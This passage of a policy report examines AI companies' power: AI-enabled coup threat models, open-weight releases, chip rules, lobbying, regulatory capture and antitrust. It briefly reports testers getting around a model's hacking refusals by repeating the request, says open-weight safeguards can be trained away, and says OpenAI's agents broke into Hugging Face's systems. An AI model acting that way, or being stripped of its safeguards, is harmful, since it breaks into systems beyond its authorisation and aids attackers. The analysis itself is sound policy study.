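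The rival might then catch up, especially if further improvements became harder to find. Hadshar accepts that the feedback from AI improving AI could be weak, in which case no developer would gain a large and lasting lead. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve self-improvement. So at least one leading company takes the forecast seriously, but it also expects its competitors to pursue self-improvement.

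Having many strong developers may reduce the risk of a coup but increase other dangers. Hadshar points out that competition can push developers to neglect safety, and that wider access to powerful models makes it easier for someone to misuse them, for example to make a biological weapon.

States also have armies, police and courts, which AI companies do not. The Pentagon's removal of Anthropic, which an appeals court upheld, shows how strongly a government can act against a supplier without using military force. Forethought responds that owning a weapon matters less if the weapon's software determines whose orders it follows. But two of the three dangers Forethought describes arise only after a government has put AI into important institutions, so for now governments can limit them by continuing to staff those institutions with people. The most speculative part of the argument is the remaining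 danger, exclusive access, which would require an advantage in strategy or hacking large enough to overcome a state that still had human soldiers.

Employees could also refuse to help. Developers still need many skilled people, who can resign or tell the public what they have seen. OpenAI's staff showed their power in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. A revolt by employees and pressure from investors brought him back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

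Staff used their power in that episode to restore a chief executive, so it doesn't show that they would restrain one. An independent review found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not because of safety concerns, so the staff were not choosing between Altman and safety. They might react differently to an order to help seize power. They will have less influence if AI takes over most of their work, and a fall in the number of people a developer needs to train a new model would be a useful early sign of this.

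### Heads of state as likelier culprits

The strongest objection is that company leaders may not be the main danger, even if much of the argument is right. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that mature democracies have resisted military coups well but have been less resistant to "executive coups", in which a head of state gradually removes the checks on their own power. He cites Venezuela as a complete example and Hungary as a recent decline in that direction. A head of state already has the legitimacy, legal authority and command of the armed forces that a company's chief executive would have to acquire in order to rule.

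AI could give such a leader better strategic advice than opponents have, particularly if the leader denied them access to equally good models. It could also replace officials and soldiers who would refuse to take part. Davidson thinks that US soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution but that current law might allow the government to program military robots simply to obey the president.

A company might still share power with a head of state, who would need someone to supply and maintain the AI and could offer contracts, protection from competitors or a say in policy in return. The supplier might resist, as Anthropic did, but the government could then turn to other suppliers, as the Pentagon did. Competition between developers therefore makes it harder for a company to seize power, but easier for a head of state to find one that will cooperate.

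Hadshar warns that closer government oversight of AI companies could prevent a company from seizing power but make it easier for officials to do so. The danger would be greatest if only the executive branch had this oversight, since a president could then use it to obtain the strongest models and keep them from Congress, the courts and political opponents.

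## Whether open-weight release reduces the companies' power

An open-weight release lets everybody download a powerful model, which prevents a few people from having exclusive access to it. The release permanently takes the finished model out of its developer's control. But it does not give anyone else the means to build the next model, and criminals and hostile armies can download the released one too.

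### What happens after a release

When Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026, seven companies offered it to their customers from the first day, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Anyone could also download the weights from four sites and train the model further on their own data.

Open weights change the outcome of the earlier pricing example, in which a newcomer with 10 million customers had costs of $660 per customer because it spent $6 billion on training. If the newcomer instead downloads an open-weight model and spends $50 million adapting it, its costs fall to $65 per customer, of which $60 is for running the model. It can charge $80 and make a profit of $150 million a year. The established firm, with costs of $120 per customer, would lose $4 billion a year if it matched that price, so it has to offer a better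 model, accept fewer customers or spend less on training.

The actual price of the cheapest model at the level of GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months, according to *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and promotes open AI. Better chips and competition among closed developers must explain part of the fall. The trend can also reverse. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its price for output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old one.

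In the same month, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, had open weights. OpenRouter's customers can easily compare prices, so they may be more sensitive to price than most buyers, and the figures leave out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79 percent used open models and 71 percent used closed ones. Half used both, which suggests that open models often supplement closed ones instead of replacing them.

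A government that downloads a model can keep using it even if the developer stops supplying it. The UK's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that providers "can't change or deprecate" a copy that someone else holds. Adding one open-weight model that is good enough for the task to the earlier calculation reduces the chance that all of the Pentagon's suppliers would refuse a request to zero. A British ministry that ran such a model on its own computers would also keep it if the United States restricted exports, though it would still need chips, engineers and, before long, a newer model.

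### What the developer keeps

Open releases vary in how open they are. Mozilla examined 16 prominent ones in August 2026, and none included the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source. Without that information, someone who downloads a model cannot reproduce it or check what data it was trained on. Licences also vary. Muse Spark Open's licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers, but not all, use the model for free.

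David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* in 2024 that even the most open AI does little by itself to reduce the power of large companies. They accepted that openness can let people inspect, reuse and extend a model. But a few firms still control the computing power, the data, the labour that prepares the data, and many of the standard programming tools. For instance, most AI researchers use PyTorch, which Meta created, so when outsiders use it to improve models, Meta can easily adopt their work.

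Open models hardly competed on price with the leading closed ones in 2024, but they do now, which weakens part of this argument. The argument still holds for computing power, including the power needed to run a finished model. Two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers can run Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, for one person or a small office. A company with a million customers needs a data centre, probably rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

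Hosts can also reserve the fastest version of an open model for themselves. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on December 1, 2026, but is previewing a "Turbo" mode that runs only on Amazon's own chips. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) gives Turbo's speed as 2,200 tokens per second, compared with more than 400 for Amazon's standard service.

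A developer can also stop releasing open weights, as Meta's record shows. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights leaked within about a week. It published Llama 2 that July for most commercial uses. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg called open-source AI "the path forward", but a year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in 2026, then published weights again in October. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) describes this as a reversal. Meta is keeping a stronger model, Muse Wonder, proprietary, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). A business that had relied on Meta could keep using its old Llama model throughout, but Meta had no obligation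 to release a new one.

### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score as an open one. On December 3, 2026, the best closed model scored 368 on an index of general capability. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

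Other estimates of the gap between open and closed models depend on the skill and the test. AISI measured the gap in hacking, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists findings on both hacking and general capability. Mozilla calculated how much later open models become able to complete tasks of the same length as closed models. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on nine public tests and eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

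| What was compared | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General capability, December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months |
| General capability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Hacking, July 2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
| Public tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 months |
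| Private tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between public and private tests suggests that some open models have learned to do well on familiar kinds of question. Amazon's own figures support this. On DeepSWE, a programming test, Ergo scored 74.2, beating Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which scored about 71. Amazon (2026) reports that on tasks from its businesses that it had kept out of training, Ergo scored 65.4, Opus 85.3 and GPT-6 Astra 80.8. Kimi K3.1 Pro led on DeepSWE but scored only 58.6 on Amazon's tasks. Amazon chose those tasks and has a reason to favour Ergo over Kimi, but it has little reason to make Ergo look worse than its closed rivals.

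All of these figures start from the closed model's public release, so a developer that used its model internally for two months before release had a lead two months longer than the table shows.

### Chinese developers and US chip rules

Seven of the eight open models in OpenRouter's top ten came from Chinese developers. Much of the open-weight competition that American companies face therefore comes from China, and the US government can influence how strong that competition is.

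The administration has not settled on a policy. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes draft measures against Chinese open models, including one that would have required companies hosting them to guarantee security and accept liability for breaches. Officials who feared stifling innovation blocked the drafts. In the summer of 2026, officials considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on US cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, but backed off after Silicon Valley objected, according to New York Times reporting relayed by The Decoder. The administration then defended open weights in general while accusing Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model through distillation, or training one model on another's answers (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026).

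OpenAI and Anthropic have since made distillation harder. This is partly why the Chinese developer Z.ai missed its November date for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the meantime.

A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, may slow Chinese developers further. They had been using Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. The rule requires a licence for chips in any data centre, or group of linked data centres, that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance. One H100 chip has about 15,800 units,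 so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

If the rule works, American developers will face slower competition from open models, but that alone does not make it regulatory capture. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it to stop companies from getting around existing chip controls. Anthropic has lobbied on export controls, but there is no public evidence that any developer's lobbying produced this rule. The rule's security benefit might also justify the loss of competition. Still, anyone who counts on open weights to limit the power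 of American AI companies is relying heavily on Chinese companies that the US government is trying to slow down.

### When a few months matter

METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, judged by how long they take a skilled person. If the best closed models' task length doubles every d months and open models are L months behind, then:

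closed task length ÷ open task length = 2^(L ÷ d)

By Mozilla's figures, open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, and the length of the tasks that models can manage doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore manage tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. When closed models can manage 12-hour tasks, open ones can manage tasks of about seven hours. The difference hardly matters for a one-hour task.

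Suppose a city office would save $100,000 a month by using AI to draft routine letters. If it waits four months for a good enough open model, it loses $400,000 of the $6 million it could have saved over a five-year plan, or about 7 percent. It could avoid most of that loss by renting a closed model in the meantime.

Suppose an intelligence agency has exclusive access to a closed model that can break into 200 foreign networks a month. Once an equally good open model appears, defenders use it to find and fix their weaknesses, and the number falls to ten a month. In four months of exclusive access, the agency breaks into 800 networks, compared with 40 if everyone had received the model at once. If the developer also gave the agency the model two months before its public release, the total would be 1,200 over six months, and the agency would still have what it stole once the open model appeared.

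Open models therefore weaken a company's hold over ordinary customers much more than they weaken the brief strategic advantages discussed in the argument about AI-enabled coups. The second example also assumes that defenders act as soon as they get the open model. If attackers are faster, publication may increase break-ins for a while.

### Openness as a political strategy

A company can favour openness on principle and also profit from it. Zuckerberg's 2024 essay gave both principled and commercial reasons, and Lambert's *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (2026) recommends it as one of the clearest explanations of why Meta releases models. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta's business was not selling access to models, so giving them away cost it less than it would cost a company like OpenAI. He also did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed platform the way its apps depend on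 Apple's phones.

Widder, Whittaker and West add that companies use the language of openness to influence regulation. A firm can say that its free models are proof of competition, or that rules would hurt students and volunteers, even if the firm itself would gain most from an exemption.

The European Union's AI Act is a test of this claim. In 2023, GitHub (which Microsoft owns), Hugging Face and several non-profit groups campaigned for lighter duties on open-source developers. An expert at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that industry had tried to weaken the Act by defining the open-source exemption broadly. The final law excuses open models from some documentation duties, unless they are large enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. In 2025 the European Commission added that a model does not qualify if its licence restricts use above a certain number of users, as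 Llama's did by requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. The exemption helps universities and small developers more than Meta, so it is a poor example of capture.

Protecting open release was also a main argument against California's SB 1047. Critics, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, said the bill would discourage anyone from publishing weights, because a developer could not shut down copies on other people's computers or prevent strangers from misusing a modified version. Legislators responded by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled and by making anyone who spent at least $10 million modifying a model responsible for the result. These changes answered the objection about shutdowns, but the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care against dangerous uses of cheaper modifications.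 That duty would have been a real burden on open release, though the bill was meant to address those dangerous uses.

Some supporters of open models accuse closed developers of seeking rules that would burden their open rivals, as David Sacks did when he said Anthropic did not want the competition. The accusation has some logic, because a company that runs its model on its own servers can easily comply with a duty to monitor users or withdraw a faulty model, but one that has published the weights cannot. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that US rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems and give other countries the lead in open ones.

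But the people who make such accusations often have interests of their own. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of several claims of regulatory capture that seemed to serve the accusers, citing statements by Andreessen Horowitz, Hugging Face's chief executive Clem Delangue and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. US policy has also mostly avoided restricting open-weight models. In 2024 a Commerce Department report found no need to restrict them at the time, according to Fortune (2024). The voluntary framework for testing frontier models that the White House showed companies in August 2026 exempted open-weight models, though officials said they might include them later (Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*).

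Companies that sell closed models can also publicly support open ones. OpenAI, which sells closed models, joined Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others in a July 2026 open letter supporting open-source AI. Forlini (2026) asked in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* whether the companies meant it. Some of them have commercial reasons to support open models. Nvidia can sell chips to whoever runs them, and Microsoft's cloud offers them to its customers.

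### Military use

Llama's licence banned military use, but in November 2024 Meta made an exception for US defence and national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta called this use unauthorised. The model was small and out of date, so it probably gave China little advantage, but the case shows how little a licence does to prevent uses it bans.

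A company enforces a licence by threatening to sue. Meta could sue an American contractor that broke its terms, if it found out. But it has no practical way to sue a foreign army, see what that army does with a model on its own network, or switch the model off. A licence also does little to constrain the US armed forces when they can choose among several open models or ask for an exception, like the one Meta gave them.

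An army can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards. AISI says that people who have the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse requests. The Pentagon requested "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI, but it could get them without a supplier's agreement by modifying an open-weight model itself, though it might get worse performance.

Open weights reduce a company's leverage over armed forces, including leverage the company might use for good. Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance would have had even less effect if the Pentagon could have immediately downloaded an equally good model. People who worry mainly about unelected executives will see this loss of leverage as an advantage of open weights, but it is a drawback for those who worry about a head of state with obedient AI.

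### Limiting control and spreading danger

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This is perhaps the best recent example of what supporters want from open models, because Hugging Face did not have to rely on a closed developer. Delangue argues that the systems that stop one attack can prevent millions of others. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, is also possible only with open weights.

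The best recent evidence on the other side also comes from a Z.ai model. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, and anyone who studies the fix can work out what was wrong. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, and that the attacks required only one click from the victim.

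AISI's results add to the concern. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused hacking tasks, but the testers got around this by repeating the request a few times. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far into the network, and the simulation had no active defenders, so these are not the prices of successful attacks on a real company, but they do show that cost is no obstacle to trying.

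Attackers can misuse closed models by tricking them or stealing access, but the developer can detect an attacker, close the account and repair the safeguard. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this for copies it does not control. Publishing too early is therefore a riskier mistake than waiting too long, because a developer can always publish a model later but cannot take it back once it is released.

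So far, open models have also been less dangerous than the best closed ones. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI warns that the lag it has measured between open and closed models cannot be used to predict when open models will match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. If the usual lag holds, open models will match that jump within months, with weaker safeguards.

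Whether concentrated power or misuse is the greater danger depends on what the model can do. A model that writes, translates and programs at an ordinary level adds little to what criminals can already do, and publishing it takes real market power away from a few firms. Publishing a model that could help a small group cause mass deaths would be very hard to justify, because one user in a billion might be enough to cause them. Models that can hack fall between these cases because defenders can use them too, and whether attackers or defenders benefit more depends on how fast defenders repair their systems.

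### Delayed release, shared access and public models

A developer could delay publication until defenders have used the model to fix the weaknesses it can find, but the delay helps only until someone else publishes an equally capable model. If a US company waits 12 months and a Chinese competitor publishes such a model after six, the last six months of waiting add no protection. The current lag in hacking ability suggests that one company acting alone could give defenders about half a year.

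Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model before releasing it. In the 2025 study *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed texts relevant to biological weapons from the training data. The resulting models resisted relearning the material through as many as 10,000 steps of further training, and kept their other abilities. However, they could still use such information if someone supplied it in a prompt. The method suits narrow subjects better than it suits hacking, which relies on the same skills as ordinary programming.

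Under shared access, selected outsiders use or study a model while its developer keeps the weights, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos. This makes misuse less likely and lets the developer withdraw access, but the developer still decides who gets it. Having a public body choose the partners by published criteria would reduce the company's power but increase the government's.

Regulators could instead place duties on the companies that host open models, since most customers will not run a large model themselves. The abandoned US plan would have done this by making hosts liable for breaches in Chinese models. It would not have affected criminals with private copies, and such liability would favour the largest cloud companies, which can best afford a lawsuit.

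Publicly developed models reduce a country's dependence on private developers, who can stop releasing weights. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model, Apertus, on public supercomputers and published its weights, data and training code in 2025. Switzerland can inspect, retrain and keep improving it whatever Meta or Moonshot decides. But the largest version has 70 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as Muse Spark Open, and is far from the frontier. Governments that wanted a public frontier model would need much more money and would have to buy most of the chips from Nvidia. Like private developers, they would also have to decide whether to publish a model that could be dangerous.

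## Safeguards against capture and dependence

Each way of gaining influence needs its own remedy. For example, a law that reveals who funds a super PAC does not help an army that cannot replace its supplier. Wei and colleagues therefore matched remedies to the ways companies gain influence. Many remedies also give new power to an agency, an auditor or someone else whom the companies can then try to win over.

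### Disclosure and limits on political money

US lobbying reports do not name the officials a company met, but the European Commission has required its senior members to publish their meetings with lobbyists since 2014. A think-tank executive told Wei and colleagues that 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. Publishing the meetings let outsiders measure this imbalance but did not correct it. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted transparency rules were enough to curb industry influence, and one thought disclosing lobbyists' meetings would help only slightly. Another had attended dinners where the hosts stretched the limits on gifts as far as they could. A rule that covered only formal meetings would miss such dinners.

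For elections, Campaign Legal Center wants fuller disclosure, better enforcement of the rule that super PACs must be independent of candidates, and an end to unlimited spending. Disclosure is legally the easiest of these because, as the Brennan Center points out, the Supreme Court held by 8 to 1 in *Citizens United* that the government may require political spenders to name their donors. The proposed DISCLOSE Act would require this of every group that spends money on federal campaigns, including nonprofits like Public First Action, but Congress has failed to pass versions of it since 2010.

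Existing rules also need an agency able to enforce them. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes its complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) about Leading the Future's payments through Delaware corporations. Two of these corporations were registered on the same day, with mail centres as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). The FEC needs four votes to open an investigation and can have no more than three members from one party. For most of 2025, it had too few members to act.

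Both sides of the AI debate have exploited the gaps. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises safety-minded groups for hiding their donors. It also reports that Perplexity, an AI company barred from election spending because it is a government contractor, gave Leading the Future $100,000 through a technically separate company.

Ending unlimited political spending would require either a Supreme Court reversal or a constitutional amendment, which needs the approval of 38 states. Maine voters approved a smaller step in 2024, a $5,000 cap on donations to super PACs, but a federal judge blocked it the next year. A national cap would also have limited the industry's critics, who outspent their opponents in 2026, so it might even have helped the industry that year.

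### Waiting periods and better pay

A longer ban on lobbying makes former officials less valuable to companies, because their contacts become less useful over time. *Closing the Revolving Door*, by Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, provides good evidence that officials care about such bans. It examined payroll data on 23 million US federal employees, who face extra restrictions after leaving government if their salary exceeds a threshold. An unusually large number earned just under the threshold. In agencies that have broad regulatory powers and oversee well-paid industries, about a third of the affected staff gave up some pay to stay below it.

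The same evidence shows how officials avoid the rule, but a stricter one might keep experts out of government. A safety researcher who could not work for any AI company for two years would be barred from most of the jobs they were trained for. A government could pay people during the wait, or forbid them only from dealing with their old office. Wei and colleagues also heard that ethics offices know too little about AI companies to judge which jobs create a conflict, so the reviewers need training.

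Better pay gives officials less reason to leave. In a Mexican experiment, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) advertised government jobs at different wages, and the higher wage attracted applicants who were more able and no less interested in public service. Employing 300 government AI specialists at $600,000 each would cost $180 million a year, about 20 hours of Anthropic's sales at the October 2026 pace. The obstacle is mostly political, since few legislators want to defend paying a civil servant more than the president.

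Companies have offered to fill the government's gap in technical expertise by funding staff. This brings in expertise, but it also lets companies influence who advises lawmakers. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that more technical expertise sometimes makes offices less likely to support the most extreme regulation. That could be a benefit, but offices would have more reason to trust such advice if the public paid for it.

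### Research and computing that companies do not control

Independent research needs money that companies cannot withdraw when they dislike a result. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, has worked this way since 1980, getting half its core funding from the US government and half from vehicle makers. In 2000 it largely confirmed two studies that industry had attacked for linking air pollution to deaths. A similar institute for AI could take contributions from developers while an independent board chose the projects. It would still need access to models and usage records, which funding alone cannot provide.

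Governments have begun to provide public computing on a small scale. The US National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme, has offered computing time to academics since 2024. But it relies partly on companies whose products its users might criticise. Nvidia promised it $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft promised $20 million in cloud credits. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer that opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 chips roughly comparable to H100s. That is about 0.3 percent of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025, which is enough to test models and study small ones but not to build a rival.

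### Contracts a government can leave

A government can buy from several suppliers to avoid lock-in. In 2021 the Pentagon cancelled a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion that it had awarded to Microsoft alone. The next year it gave a replacement contract to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which compete for individual orders. Having several approved suppliers helps less if an office's staff and data are tied to one of them.

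The department in the earlier example could save $1 million a year with another supplier, but switching cost $3 million, so it would not switch with only two years left. Suppose it spends $300,000 a year on keeping its data portable and regularly testing a second model, and this cuts the cost of switching to $1 million. With two years left, switching would now save $2 million and cost $1.6 million, including two years of preparation, leaving the department $400,000 ahead. Its current supplier would also have less room to raise the price.

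The European Union's Data Act supports this approach. From January 2027, it bans cloud companies from charging customers to switch providers, but it doesn't cover the cost of retraining staff. A supplier can also avoid competition by persuading officials to write technical requirements that only its product meets.

If the Pentagon published the terms of its AI contracts, Congress and the public could see which limits it has accepted. Britain requires public bodies to publish most contracts worth more than £5 million, but it exempts sensitive defence and security work, where AI contracts raise the hardest questions. The Pentagon could publish its clauses on surveillance, autonomous weapons and the supplier's control over the model while keeping missions secret. Officials might still redact too much, so a congressional committee or inspector general would need to see the full text.

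### Antitrust

Antitrust enforcement targets the market power that gives AI companies their influence. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, for $12.9 billion. The Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report cited in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The department has also spent years investigating how Nvidia sells chips and invests in other firms. It is reportedly examining whether Nvidia avoided a merger review by licensing technology from the chip start-up Groq for $20 billion and hiring its leaders instead of buying the company.

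Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, also sees the main danger in chips. He called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" (Casper, 2026, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*), which fits the rapid changes in the developers' revenue. But he had earlier argued for giving the industry "the space to realize its full potential" (White & Case, *Eyes on AI*), so he may also be reluctant to intervene.

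Antitrust cases are slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in 2020, and a judge ordered remedies only in 2025. The remedies extended to AI by banning exclusive deals to distribute Google's Gemini app. But a frontier developer can gain or lose its lead several times in five years. Political pressure can also weaken enforcement. Roger Alford, whom the Justice Department dismissed from its antitrust division in 2025, said that well-connected lobbyists had overridden the division in a merger case.

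Antitrust law may also hinder safety by preventing a coordinated pause in AI development, as *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned in June. In September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, claiming that the companies' leaders had illegally agreed to slow down when they publicly endorsed Dario Amodei's essay. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept each company's right to slow down on its own. Public support for an idea is weaker evidence of an agreement than a private exchange of plans would be.

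AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, a request the Trump administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) raises the question of whether existing law is already enough to distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion. If Congress itself limited the pace of AI development, the companies would not need to agree on a limit. If it preferred an exemption, it could restrict the exemption to named safety measures, publish the agreements and let the exemption expire.

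#### What the FTC's subpoenas concern

The civil subpoenas that the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI on October 14, 2026, concern consumer protection, not antitrust. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* says the investigation began that summer. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive conduct, such as misleading customers about a product's safety.

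These powers address the companies' control of evidence, because a company can refuse a voluntary test but not a subpoena. The government could also use them to punish a company that has displeased it. On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It said people at other AI companies had received demands too, but named only Anthropic, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic had warned investors of disproportionate scrutiny. The incidents were serious enough to justify an investigation, but it will be fair only if the FTC treats similar incidents at other companies the same way.

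### What drug companies' fees did to their regulator

A well-staffed AI regulator needs a steady income, and AI companies are an obvious source. US drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration since 1992, and the fee for a typical new drug application is now more than $4 million. Fees cover about two-thirds of the agency's budget for regulating human drugs. A company pays whether or not the agency approves its drug. In return for the fees, the agency promises to decide most applications by a deadline, and it negotiates these promises with the industry every five years.

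Reviews became much faster. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs the agency later withdrew as unsafe had led to the loss of at most about 56,000. But Carpenter and colleagues (2012) found that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems afterwards than drugs approved at other times. So the deadlines seem to have done some harm, though the programme as a whole probably benefited patients.

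An AI regulator could collect money from AI companies without accepting the deadlines. A levy of 0.15 percent on Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined sales of about $131 billion a year would raise $197 million, enough for the 300 specialists. But if the agency imposed a rule that cut Anthropic's sales by a quarter, the agency would lose about 15 percent of its income. Congress could avoid this by fixing the agency's budget in advance and adjusting the levy's rate to raise that amount.

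### A stronger regulator is a greater prize

Companies have little reason to capture an agency that only collects reports. An agency that can block a competitor's model is worth much more to them. Suppose the weak agency provides $1 billion a year in public benefit if it stays independent and nothing if companies capture it, which has a 10 percent chance of happening. Its expected benefit is $900 million. The strong agency provides $5 billion if independent but does $4 billion of harm if captured. If p is the chance of capture:

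expected benefit of the strong agency = 5 × (1 − p) − 4 × p = 5 − 9p billion dollars

The strong agency is the better choice as long as p, its probability of being captured, is below about 46 percent, even if it is much easier to capture than the weak one. If courts and published reasons limited the harm from capture to $1 billion, that threshold would rise to about 68 percent. Limiting what a captured agency can do may therefore be as useful as trying to prevent capture.

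One safeguard against capture is to divide a regulator's powers. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Wei and colleagues also list independent reviews of new rules and the use of public advocates. Most US states already have an office that represents consumers when a utility wants to raise its prices, and an AI regulator could have a similar office to argue against the companies' lawyers.

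Other groups besides AI companies would lobby the agency. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, warns in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a central regulator would become a "legal chokepoint" for professions that AI threatens. Lawyers or doctors might ask it to require a licensed human to review AI output that competes with their work. Limiting the agency by law to severe dangers would give such groups less to ask for.

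### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who work inside a company can see unreleased models and talk to the people who build them. Some of the federal AI bills and Amodei's November outline provide for such evaluators. The closest precedent is in banking, where US regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks.

Bank regulators have sometimes had the access they needed and still failed to act. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. He found a culture of deference to banks, and one employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." At Wells Fargo, where staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, examiners from another agency knew by 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about sales practices. The agency's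 own review later found no record that they had properly investigated the complaints.

Close supervision can work, though. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) compared similar US banks and found that those that received more attention from supervisors took less risk without growing more slowly or earning less. The study measured attention rather than whether supervisors had desks at the banks, so frequent visits might provide some of the benefit.

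As a compromise, evaluators could gather information at a company for a year or two while a team elsewhere judged it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors at every US nuclear power plant, generally limits them to seven years at one site. AI evaluators might need shorter stays, because AI companies could offer them far more money. The drawback of frequent rotation is that each new evaluator must learn the company's systems.

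### Whistleblowers and hidden loyalties

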